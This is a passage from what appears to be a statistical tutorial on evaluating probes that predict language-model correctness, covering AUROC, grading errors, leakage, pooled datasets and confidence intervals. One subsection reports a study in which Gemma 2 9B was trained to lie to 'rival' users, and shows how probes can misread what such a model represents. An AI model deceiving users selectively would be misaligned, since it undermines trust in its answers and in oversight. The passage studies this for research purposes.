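Bulut ran a test of this kind with rules he had fixed in advance. His baseline used a human difficulty rating, the topic, five counts from the problem's text and the model's name. He then added 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the average uncertainty and how much the hidden state changes from token to token. AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853 for predicting whether a long solution would succeed, but fell from 0.875 to 0.785 for predicting whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch with a smaller token budget.

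More information can't make the best possible predictor worse, so the drop must come from fitting or from noise. The test sets had only 33 and 25 runs. For the first outcome, leaving out the human difficulty rating raised the baseline from 0.828 to 0.914. As Bulut says, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from the added features.

With a full hidden state, the fitting problem is much worse. The formula for a difference-in-means probe in the previous section shows how thousands of dimensions can drown out a few surface features. Take 200 training examples per class, three surface features whose best combination separates the classes by one standard deviation, and 2,560 hidden dimensions whose best combination separates them by two. If all the features are independent, the approximate test AUROCs are:

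| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Surface features | 0.76 |
| Hidden state | 0.70 |
| Both, in a single probe | 0.74 |
| Both, combined as two scores | 0.81 |

The hidden state adds 0.05 to AUROC, but a researcher who puts all 2,563 features into a single probe would see AUROC fall from 0.76 to 0.74 and conclude that the hidden state adds nothing. The single probe does badly because it has to estimate 2,560 noisy weights, and their errors outweigh the contribution of the three well-estimated weights. Compressing the inputs first can also hurt the probe. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation, and one standardised length feature added to 2,560 standardised hidden dimensions accounts for only 1/2,561 of the total variation, so the analysis may discard it.

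The better method is to train the probe separately and add its score for each output to the baseline as a single feature. The combined predictor must be fitted on outputs that the probe wasn't trained on. Otherwise the probe will look far more accurate than it is, and the combined predictor will give its score too much weight.

Subhnil and colleagues added their probe's score to the eleven text features. For the smaller model, this raised AUROC by 0.037 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.040), from 0.778 to about 0.815. So the hidden states improve on the text features alone, but only slightly.

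### Why difficulty has no fixed share

A probe's signal generally can't be divided into shares, such as 60% from difficulty and 40% from the particular answer, because predictors overlap. In Di Cicco's study, prompt length recovers 41% of the probe's performance, yet the probe keeps 90% of its performance after he removes length. These figures add up to 131%, so they can't be shares of one total.

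In Subhnil and colleagues' results, the share of performance attributed to the text features depends on whether they are added before or after the probe. If they are added first, they account for 0.278 of the combined 0.315 AUROC above chance (0.5), or 88%. The probe scores 0.814 on its own, and adding the text features to it raises AUROC by only about 0.002, less than 1% of that total. Both calculations are correct. Most of the predictive information is available from either source, so each calculation attributes it to the source added first.

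Averaging over the two orders, a rule known as the Shapley value, would give the text features 44%. The rule produces a single figure only by dividing the shared part equally, and the data don't show that an equal split is right.

The same problem applies to difficulty. A hard question may make a model uncertain, and that uncertainty may both appear in its hidden states and lead to a wrong answer. A probe that detects the uncertainty is then responding both to difficulty and to the state that caused the error. Within-question AUROC measures how well a probe separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is fixed. It can't measure how much difficulty contributed to a pooled AUROC of 0.85, because almost none of the pairs used to compute the pooled figure share a question.

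## Errors in labels, data splits and pooled test sets

A probe can get a high AUROC by predicting something other than correctness. This happens when the labels record something else, when the grader makes systematic mistakes, or when researchers split or combine their data in a way that gives the probe clues it won't have on new questions.

### What the label records

Across five model variants, Goel and colleagues' probe had an AUROC above 0.98 for detecting errors inserted into arithmetic chains, but only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting whether an error had made the final answer wrong.

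The second label is 1 if the model gets the final answer right with the clean chain and wrong with the corrupted one. A label of 0 therefore covers both problems the model still solves with the corrupted chain and problems it gets wrong with both. The four standard variants solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the one with extended reasoning solved 13%, so most of the zeros are problems the model got wrong even with the clean chain.

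Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 corrupted problems right, gets 10 wrong because of the inserted error, and would have got the other 70 wrong anyway. The label is 1 for the 10 answers spoiled by the error and 0 for the other 90. A score that perfectly separated right final answers from wrong ones would rank the 10 spoiled answers above the 20 right ones but tie them with the other 70, so its AUROC on this label would be only 0.61.

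The test was also small. Each model gave 258 responses, three per problem, so there were 86 problems, of which at most about 27 could count as spoiled. With 27 spoiled problems and 59 others, a probe that guessed at random would score an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.63 95% of the time. The study shows that the probe isn't a strong predictor of spoiled answers, but the test was too small to rule out a weak one.

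A program, rather than the model, introduced the errors. The researchers therefore know exactly which chains contain an error, and each corrupted chain has an error-free version of equal difficulty. But a model's hidden states may respond to an inserted error simply because the text looks odd.

Goel and colleagues probed the last token at the embedding layer, before any computation, and found an AUROC of exactly 0.500. After one layer, it rose by 0.38 to 0.41. They conclude that the signal comes from computation rather than from the tokens themselves. However, the last token's embedding contains no information about earlier tokens, so a probe there would score 0.5 whenever all prompts end in the same token. One layer can bring in information about a strange number or unit earlier in the text, but it probably can't check multi-step arithmetic.

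The probe learned more than the features of particular error types. After training on four of the five types, it still scored above 0.91 on the fifth. But a model presumably treats its own mistakes as plausible, so a probe meant to detect them needs to be tested on answers the model wrote. Lee and colleagues' direction, fitted on supplied answers, fell to 0.477 on such answers.

### Labels that coincide in training

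Even when every label is accurate, the training data may not determine what the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an "ally" or a "rival" asks the model for it. The model should tell allies the true bit and rivals the other one.

On ally prompts, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these prompts gets the same labels and ends up with the same weights whichever of the two the researcher wants it to detect. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival prompts, the two labels are opposites, so a probe with AUROC $A$ for the true bit has AUROC $1 - A$ for the prescribed answer.

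Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit with rivals, while the same scores had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A researcher who thought of it as a truth probe might conclude from the first figure alone that the model had stopped representing the truth.

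Training on ally and rival prompts together separates the two labels, and a probe trained this way scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same hidden states. This shows that the bit is still linearly readable. However, the probe also had 700 training examples instead of about 350, including labelled rival prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The probe may also be reading a copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit.

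Aliasing doesn't force a probe to follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Validating on more ally prompts can't show whether a probe follows the truth or the prescribed answer. For one version of the prompt with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified held-out ally prompts perfectly, but on rival prompts one scored 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986.

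A milder version of this problem affects correctness probes. Gulati and Wunder probe a model while it judges its own answer, with labels that record whether the answer is correct. The model's judgment is usually right, so a probe that tracked only that judgment would also do well. They acknowledge that separating the two would require testing the probe on answers the model misjudges, which they didn't do. In use, a probe that only tracks the model's judgment will miss wrong answers that the model judges to be correct.

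### Random grading errors

Suppose the label measures the right property, but the grader sometimes assigns it incorrectly. Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong labels among outputs marked correct, and $\beta$ the share among outputs marked incorrect. Assume for now that the grader's errors are unrelated to the probe's score within both the truly correct and the truly incorrect outputs.

Measured AUROC compares each output marked correct with each output marked incorrect. If the true AUROC is $A$, these comparisons divide as follows:

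| Marked correct | Marked incorrect | Share of pairs | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | Truly incorrect | $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ | $A$ |
| Truly correct | Truly correct | $(1-\alpha)\beta$ | 0.5 |
| Truly incorrect | Truly incorrect | $\alpha(1-\beta)$ | 0.5 |
| Truly incorrect | Truly correct | $\alpha\beta$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying each share by its expected result and adding them up gives

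$$A_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1-\alpha-\beta)(A - 0.5)$$

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) proves this relation for data in which some examples labeled negative are really positive. This happens in protein experiments, for example, where a positive result is fairly conclusive but the absence of one isn't. The paper credits Menon and colleagues with an equivalent formula from 2015.

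With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, the margin over chance shrinks by a fifth. A full probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 measures 0.82, and a reduced probe with 0.80 measures 0.74. The measures of recovered performance react differently:

| Measure | True labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Chance-corrected recovery | 75% | 75% |
| Headroom closed, with the reduced probe as baseline | 50% | 31% |

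Chance-corrected recovery doesn't change because the same factor multiplies its numerator and denominator. Performance gap recovered (PGR) also stays the same if the researchers measure the floor, the ceiling and the probe with the same noisy labels. Headroom closed falls because its maximum is still set at 1, although a perfect probe would now score only 0.90.

If $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, the noise also leaves the expected order of probes unchanged. Researchers can therefore use noisy validation labels to choose between probes without knowing either error rate. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar point about training classifiers to maximise AUROC.

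Comparisons between models are less safe, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the base rate as well as the grader. Suppose a grader mislabels 5% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones. If half the outputs are correct, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.86. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the grader marks 95 of the 100 incorrect outputs as incorrect, along with 45 correct ones, so $\beta$ is 45/140, or 0.32. A true AUROC of 0.90 is then measured as 0.77. A probe on a more accurate model can therefore look worse because grading mistakes make up a larger share of the apparent errors.

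Researchers can correct a measured AUROC for label errors by regrading a sample by hand to estimate the share of wrong labels among outputs marked correct ($\alpha$) and among those marked incorrect ($\beta$), then dividing the AUROC's margin over 0.5 by $1 - \alpha - \beta$. If they find 5 wrong labels among 100 outputs marked correct and 15 among 100 marked incorrect, the factor is 0.80, and a measured AUROC of 0.78 becomes 0.85. With samples this small, uncertainty in the factor alone gives the corrected AUROC a plausible range of about 0.82 to 0.89.

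### Grading errors that depend on length

The correction fails if the grader's errors are related to the probe's score. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) uses corrupted labels to estimate the best AUROC any classifier could achieve. It has a similar limit because its noise model doesn't cover errors that depend arbitrarily on the individual example.

Answer length often links the two. Many automatic graders measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. One, ROUGE-L F1, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then takes the harmonic mean. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" gets 0.67, while "The capital of France is Paris" gets 0.29. Papers often count an answer as correct if it scores at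 least 0.5, so the second answer would be labeled wrong.

A confidence score that multiplies token probabilities tends to fall as answers get longer. If the grader also marks too many long answers as incorrect, some of the errors the score appears to predict are really grading mistakes.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of scoring uncertainty, including logistic probes, under seven graders, with four models and four question sets. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods under graders based on word overlap or text embeddings, but it came last when another language model did the grading.

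Four people judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B to test which graders were reliable. The language-model graders agreed best with the human judgments. The other graders were very sensitive to the cutoff between correct and incorrect, and the best cutoff varied with the task and how wordy the answers were.

When grading errors are unrelated to the score, the measured AUROC shrinks towards 0.5, as in the formula above. Santilli and colleagues derive this shrinkage but call AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case, which is true only in the sense that no method gains an advantage. When the errors are related to the score, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low, and by a different amount for each method.

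A hypothetical example shows the effect on recovery. Suppose a test set has 100 short answers and 100 long ones, half of each correct. A score that uses only length, ranking short answers above long ones, has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 correct long answers, it marks 80 answers correct, 50 of them short, and 120 incorrect, 70 of them long. The length score's AUROC rises to the average of 50/80 and 70/120, or 0.60.

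Suppose a hidden-state probe on the same answers has a true AUROC of 0.80 and its score is unrelated to length. The grader's mistakes are random with respect to that score, so the probe's measured AUROC falls to 0.75. Length now seems to recover 42% of the probe's performance, when the true figure is zero. A probe trained on labels from the same grader could also learn to detect length, which would raise its measured AUROC when it is tested on that grader's labels.

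Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model graders, but only after checking them against human judgments on the task being evaluated. They warn that the grader's errors may again be related to the uncertainty score's errors if the same model produces both the grades and the score. Their human check can't reveal mistakes in the reference answers, because the annotators had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge.

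Gulati and Wunder's grader for the MATH benchmark makes another kind of systematic error. It treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. A probe could detect the form because it is visible in the text. Gulati and Wunder didn't check how many labels this affects.

### The same question in training and test data

Researchers often sample several answers to each question. If they sample ten per question and randomly assign 80% of all answers to the training set, nearly every question in the test set also has answers in the training set, about eight on average. A probe with thousands of weights can learn to recognise those questions and associate each with how often its answers were correct.

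Question difficulty is a strong predictor of correctness, and Bulut's difficulty proxy alone scored 0.873 on maths problems. If a model always got the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, a probe that had memorised the training questions would score 1 on a random split of the answers and about 0.5 on new questions. A probe on the last token of the question doesn't have to generalise to do well on the random split, because all answers to a question share exactly the same hidden state at that position.

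Grouped splits prevent this by keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split. Researchers should also group the splits within the training data that they use to choose layers, neurons and penalties. Gulati and Wunder report a leak of this kind in their own work. They repeated examples of the rarer class to balance the training data, then set aside part of that data for validation, so copies of the same answer could land in both parts. The test set wasn't affected, but the validation scores may have been too high.

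Leakage can also distort recovery, because a full probe has more weights for memorising questions than a reduced probe. Suppose the full probe scores 0.90 on a random split and 0.80 on a grouped split, while a probe on 50 neurons scores 0.75 on both. Chance-corrected recovery is then 63% on the random split and 83% on the grouped split.

Goel and colleagues compared the two kinds of split and found that AUROC changed by at most 0.003. This is good evidence that leakage didn't inflate their result, but it doesn't show that leakage is harmless elsewhere. Each of their problems appears in both clean and corrupted versions, so a probe can't predict the label just by recognising the problem. In ordinary correctness data it often can, because some questions are much harder than others.

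Keeping each question in one fold may not be enough. Goel and colleagues generated their 500 problems from 12 templates, about 40 per template on average, so a test problem usually closely resembles some training problems. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026), which probes for social bias rather than correctness, uses a stricter split that keeps all examples from a template together. Jayabahu split the game's prompts at random and notes that the same prompt setup can recur in both training and test data, so the 1.000 is weak evidence of how the probe would do on new kinds of prompt. The right group to hold out depends on the claim, so someone who says that a probe works on new topics should hold out whole topics.

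### Pooling datasets

Combining several datasets into one test set can raise AUROC without improving error detection. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right in dataset A and 400 of 1,000 in dataset B. A score that is 1 for every answer in A and 0 for every answer in B has an AUROC of 0.5 within each dataset, because all answers in the same dataset are tied.

On the combined data, 800 of the 1,200 correct answers score 1, and 600 of the 800 incorrect ones score 0. The AUROC is the average of 0.667 and 0.75, or 0.708. For two datasets of equal size with shares of correct answers $p$ and $q$, where $p$ belongs to the dataset with the higher score,

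$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2\,(p+q)(2-p-q)}$$

so the score is at chance only if the base rates are equal.

Pooling can also make a good probe look no better than chance. With the same two datasets, a probe could rank the answers perfectly within each but give every answer in B a higher score than any in A. It would then wrongly rank all 480,000 pairs of a correct answer from A and an incorrect one from B. That is half of the 960,000 pairs, so the pooled AUROC would be 0.5.

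Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found the first problem in a well-known benchmark. RAGTruth contains responses to three tasks: turning structured data into text, answering questions and summarising. Human annotators marked which responses contain claims that the source material doesn't support. The team tested ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's attention and feed-forward activity, and got these AUROCs:

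| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text | 0.395 | 0.668 | 0.508 |
| Question answering | 0.636 | 0.650 | 0.597 |
| Summaries | 0.577 | 0.534 | 0.559 |
| All three pooled | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.753 |

For every model, the pooled AUROC is higher than the AUROC on any single task, because data-to-text responses contain errors far more often than responses on the other tasks. For Llama 2 7B, the published results are consistent with a test set of 150 responses per task, with errors in 123 data-to-text responses, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, which is 0.212 above chance, or 91% of ReDeEP's margin over chance on the pooled test set.

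With those counts, only 27% of the pairs in the pooled AUROC compare two responses to the same task. ReDeEP ranks about 55% of these pairs correctly, and about 80% of the pairs from different tasks.

A logistic probe on hidden states had the same problem, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 on the separate tasks and 0.795 overall. These figures nearly match the probe's average recall over the two classes, which suggests that the team computed them from yes/no predictions, so graded scores might give higher AUROCs. A probe could easily tell the tasks apart because data-to-text prompts contain JSON. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe to recognise that task, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0.

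The simplest remedy is to compute AUROC separately for each dataset and report those values along with their average. A probe then gains no advantage from recognising the dataset, just as within-question AUROC gives it none for recognising a hard question. Pooled AUROC is still relevant if users will rank outputs from several tasks together, but the test mixture should then match the one they will see, and the probe should beat a classifier given only the task's identity.

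### Excluded answers

Researchers usually drop outputs they can't grade. Gulati and Wunder excluded 1,682 of 63,876 solutions, nearly all because the model ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. That is under 3% overall, but for Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH test set it was 534 of 5,000. Counting those truncated solutions as wrong would have raised the model's error rate there from 49.4% to 54.8%.

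A larger token limit would have only partly fixed this problem. In a separate run with a limit of 12,288 tokens, three times the original, Llama still did not finish 37% of its truncated problems. Excluding truncated problems therefore removes some solutions that were just long and others that the model might never have stopped writing.

Its effect on AUROC depends on how the probe would have scored those solutions. The probe's AUROC for Llama on MATH was 0.865, with about 2,208 errors in the test set. Adding 534 more errors gives

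$$\frac{2208 \times 0.865 + 534\,x}{2742}$$

where $x$ is the AUROC for separating correct solutions from truncated ones. If the probe ranked every truncated solution below every correct one, the total would rise to 0.89. If it couldn't tell them apart, the total would fall to 0.79. Gulati and Wunder say that they don't know how the exclusion affects the comparison between their probe and the model's own judgment.

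Whether to include solutions cut off by the token limit depends on how the probe will be used. A test of whether it can find mistakes in finished solutions should exclude the truncated ones and report how many there were. If the probe is for a system that has to return an answer, running out of tokens is a failure and belongs in the test set. A token counter can catch all of these failures, so the surface baseline should include one.

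## Uncertainty in AUROC differences and recovery ratios

A reduced probe with an AUROC of 0.74 recovers 80% of the above-chance performance of a full probe whose AUROC is 0.80. A different sample of test questions would give somewhat different AUROCs and a different percentage. The standard error estimates how much a result would vary across such samples, and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of their average.

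### The standard error of one AUROC

Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC $A$ in the same 1982 paper that explained AUROC as a count of pairs:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random correct outputs both outrank the same incorrect one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one correct output outranks two incorrect ones. Both depend on the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil recommend the approximations

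$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

which are exact if the scores in each class follow exponential distributions. At $A = 0.5$, the formula reduces to the one for the spread of chance results.

When both classes are reasonably large, the formula is close to

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{Q_2 - A^2}{n_1} + \frac{Q_1 - A^2}{n_0}$$

Adding incorrect outputs shrinks only the term with $n_0$. If correct outputs are rare, the other term is much larger and stays the same. For an AUROC of 0.80, the full formula gives:

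| Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.045 |
| 12 | 188 | 0.078 |
| 12 | 1,880 | 0.077 |
| 24 | 188 | 0.056 |

Collecting 1,692 more incorrect outputs barely helps, while 12 more correct ones cut the standard error by more than a quarter.

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, ran into this problem with two 3-billion-parameter models, compressed to run on phones and laptops. They asked each model 200 TriviaQA questions. Llama 3.2 got 12 right and Qwen2.5 got 5. They then compared four error detectors, none of which uses hidden states. Token margin measures the model's confidence in the words it wrote. The other three compare the answer with five more sampled answers or compare those samples with each other: the lexical baseline measures shared wording, semantic entropy measures how many different meanings the samples have, and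 SelfCheckGPT counts contradictions. The table shows AUROCs with 95% intervals:

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

The intervals are 0.13 to 0.36 wide and overlap within each model, so they don't show which detector is best for either model. Mittal and Mittal say this but also conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. With four detectors, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. All four Qwen results are also within 0.036 of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

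The Qwen intervals are probably too narrow. Mittal and Mittal computed them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new test sets from the original one and recalculates the AUROC each time. Every resample drew on the same five correct answers, so the intervals don't capture how much the AUROC might change with a different five. For token margin on Qwen, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.098, or an interval about 0.38 wide, compared with 0.13 from the bootstrap. That formula is also only approximate here, but a wide interval is plausible because moving one correct answer from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.20.

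### Comparing two probes on the same outputs

Two probes tested on the same outputs tend to do well or badly together, because a test set with many obvious errors raises both AUROCs. If $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROCs across repeated test sets, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

Suppose two probes have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77, each with a standard error of 0.02. If the probes had separate test sets, $r$ would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be 0.028, so the gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same outputs and $r$ were 0.8, the standard error would be 0.013 and the 95% interval for the gap would be about 0.005 to 0.055, which excludes zero.

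The separate intervals for these probes, 0.76 to 0.84 and 0.73 to 0.81, overlap considerably. Overlap therefore doesn't show that two probes are equally good. Mishra and colleagues make this point and add that intervals that don't overlap are a conservative sign of a real difference. However, they also call their choice of layer stable because a median of eight layers had intervals that overlapped with the best layer's. They tested all the layers on the same questions, so a paired comparison might have shown differences between some of them.

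The same applies to the detectors on Llama. The lexical baseline leads semantic entropy by 0.145, and their intervals imply standard errors of about 0.04 and 0.09. This lead is 1.4 standard errors if the two results are uncorrelated, but 2.3 if their correlation is 0.8. Researchers could run a paired test because Mittal and Mittal have released the scores for each question, but with 12 correct answers, even that would be rough.

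### The DeLong method

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, showed how to estimate the standard error of the difference directly from the scores, with no assumption about their distribution:

1. For each output and each probe, find the share of the output's correct–incorrect pairs that the probe ranks in the right order, counting ties as one half.
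2. Subtract one probe's share from the other's for every output.
3. Compute the variance of these differences among the correct outputs and divide by $n_1$. Do the same for the incorrect outputs and divide by $n_0$.
4. Add the two results and take the square root.

Take the eight outputs from the ROC curve example, where the original probe's AUROC is 0.767. Suppose a new probe raises the lowest-scoring correct output from 0.4 to 0.65 and leaves the other scores unchanged. These are the shares of pairs ranked in the right order:

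| Output and original score | Original probe | New probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Correct, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Correct, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Incorrect, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Incorrect, 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Incorrect, 0.4 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Incorrect, 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Incorrect, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The average difference in each class is 0.10, which is the gain in AUROC. The variance of the differences is 0.030 among the three correct outputs and 0.022 among the five incorrect ones, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.030/3 + 0.022/5} = 0.12$. Treating the two AUROCs as independent would have given 0.24. To test the difference, researchers divide it by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. This approximation requires far more than eight outputs.

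### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap gives an interval for the same difference and adapts more easily to unusual designs:

1. Score every test output with both probes.
2. Draw as many questions as the test set contains, with replacement, and include all the answers to each one. A question drawn twice counts twice.
3. Compute both AUROCs on this resample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

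Both probes must use the same resample in step 3. Drawing separate resamples would lose the correlation between the AUROCs and give an interval for an unpaired comparison.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) studies what a model's stated confidence predicts. Models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. For GPT-4o on 2,000 short factual questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.587 for correctness and 0.707 for the later decision. The 95% interval for the difference, from 1,000 paired bootstrap resamples, was 0.09 to 0.15. The bootstrap can compare one score's AUROCs on two different sets of labels without modification, whereas the usual DeLong method compares two scores on one set of labels.

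Resampling whole questions matters because answers to the same question aren't independent. Masoomi and colleagues collected three solutions to each of 86 maths problems. If all three solutions to a problem always had the same score and the same label, the 258 solutions would contain no more information than 86. Resampling individual solutions would then make the standard error too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7.

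If each question has one correct and one incorrect version, treating the two versions as independent can make confidence intervals too narrow or too wide. Mishra and colleagues resample both versions together because they say the intervals would otherwise be too narrow. This is true if facts the model knows well get a very high score for the correct version and a very low one for the incorrect version. But if certain topics raise both scores, the shared shift cancels in the comparison between the two versions, and treating them as independent makes the intervals too wide. Resampling the versions together handles both cases.

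### When one predictor contains the other

To test what a probe's score adds to a surface baseline, researchers compare the baseline with a model that also includes the score. These models are nested, because the larger one becomes the baseline if the score's weight is zero. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong Test to Compare AUCs for Nested Models*, showed that the DeLong test can fail for nested models when researchers fit and test them on the same data.

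If the probe's score adds nothing, its fitted weight will be close to zero, and the models with and without it will rank the outputs almost identically. The difference in AUROC and its estimated standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio doesn't follow a normal distribution. In simulations, Demler and colleagues found that the test was too conservative for small and moderate effects, so a feature could be clearly related to the outcome and still appear not to improve AUROC.

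A recommended first step is to test whether the new feature is associated with the outcome. For a probe, researchers could fit a logistic regression with and without its score and compare the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test. If the result is significant, they can report the gain in AUROC with a confidence interval. The probe's scores must come from outputs it wasn't trained on.

The difficulty is smaller when researchers fit both models on training data and compare them on new outputs, because each model's scoring rule is then fixed. Even so, a nonsignificant DeLong test is weak evidence that a probe adds nothing.

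### Test items, training sets and random seeds

The DeLong method and the ordinary bootstrap measure only the uncertainty from a limited sample of test outputs. This is enough for choosing between two finished probes to use on similar questions. A researcher who claims that one probing method produces better probes than another also has to consider how the results would change with different training data. If the probing method involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights or a random draw of 500 neurons, the results may also depend on the random seed.

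Suppose test sampling contributes a standard error of 0.02, different training sets make the AUROC vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, and different seeds with 0.01. If these sources are independent, the total uncertainty for one run is

$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.01^2} = 0.037$$

Averaging ten seeds on the same data reduces this uncertainty only to 0.036. But the standard error across the seeds would be about 0.003, so a paper that reported only that figure would understate the uncertainty by more than a factor of ten.

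To measure the effect of training data, researchers have to refit the probe on different samples. When there is little data, they can resample the training and test questions separately, because resampling everything before the split would put copies of the same question in both sets.

Kumaran refitted a linear regression in every resample of one of his bootstraps, so the intervals include the uncertainty in its coefficients. The regression predicted stated confidence from the model's token probabilities, and he tested the part of stated confidence it could not predict.

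For his hidden-state probes, however, he used the Hanley–McNeil formula. The probes read Gemma 4's hidden state just after the answer and had AUROCs of 0.66 for correctness and 0.94 for the later decision. With 2,000 questions, the formula gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.01, which excludes variation from training. That variation is unlikely to explain the 0.28 gap between the two AUROCs, but it could matter for a gap of 0.02.

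### Why cross-validation folds aren't independent

Some researchers treat cross-validation folds as repeated experiments. Ashuach and colleagues compared their self and external probes using paired t-tests across ten folds. An ordinary t-test divides the average difference by $s/\sqrt{10}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ten differences. This assumes the ten differences are independent.

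In ten-fold cross-validation, however, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples. If an unusual group of questions favours one method, it shifts the results of most folds in the same direction. The spread between folds doesn't include this shared error, so $s/\sqrt{10}$ underestimates the standard error.

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction for repeated random splits. If $J$ results each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

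$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

but the expected value of $s^2$ is only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The ratio of these two quantities is $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$. The data can't give a reliable estimate of $\rho$, so Nadeau and Bengio set it to the share of examples in the test set. The corrected standard error is then

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

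Researchers often apply the same formula to cross-validation. With ten folds, the expression under the root is $1/10 + 1/9$, so the standard error becomes 1.45 times as large. Suppose the average difference is 0.010 and $s$ is 0.012. The ordinary test gives $t = 2.64$ and $p = 0.03$, while the corrected test gives $t = 1.81$ and $p = 0.10$. For Ashuach and colleagues, the correction would reduce every $t$-value by about a third. Some of their significant differences might no longer be significant, although the advantage they found on factual questions also appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

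The ordinary formula understates uncertainty more as the number of repeated random splits grows. Masoomi and colleagues repeated an 80/20 split ten times and resampled the ten results, which gave an AUROC of 0.88 for the smallest model, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.91. With 1,000 splits, such an interval would shrink almost to nothing, even though the dataset would still have only 86 problems. The Nadeau–Bengio standard error for ten splits is 1.87 times the ordinary one, which would widen the interval to roughly 0.82 to 0.94.

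Masoomi and colleagues resampled the 86 problems themselves when they predicted problem difficulty instead of correctness. The AUROC for the same model was 0.90, with a much wider interval of 0.82 to 0.97. The two tasks differ, but this interval gives some idea of how uncertain an AUROC estimated from 86 problems can be.

### An interval for recovery

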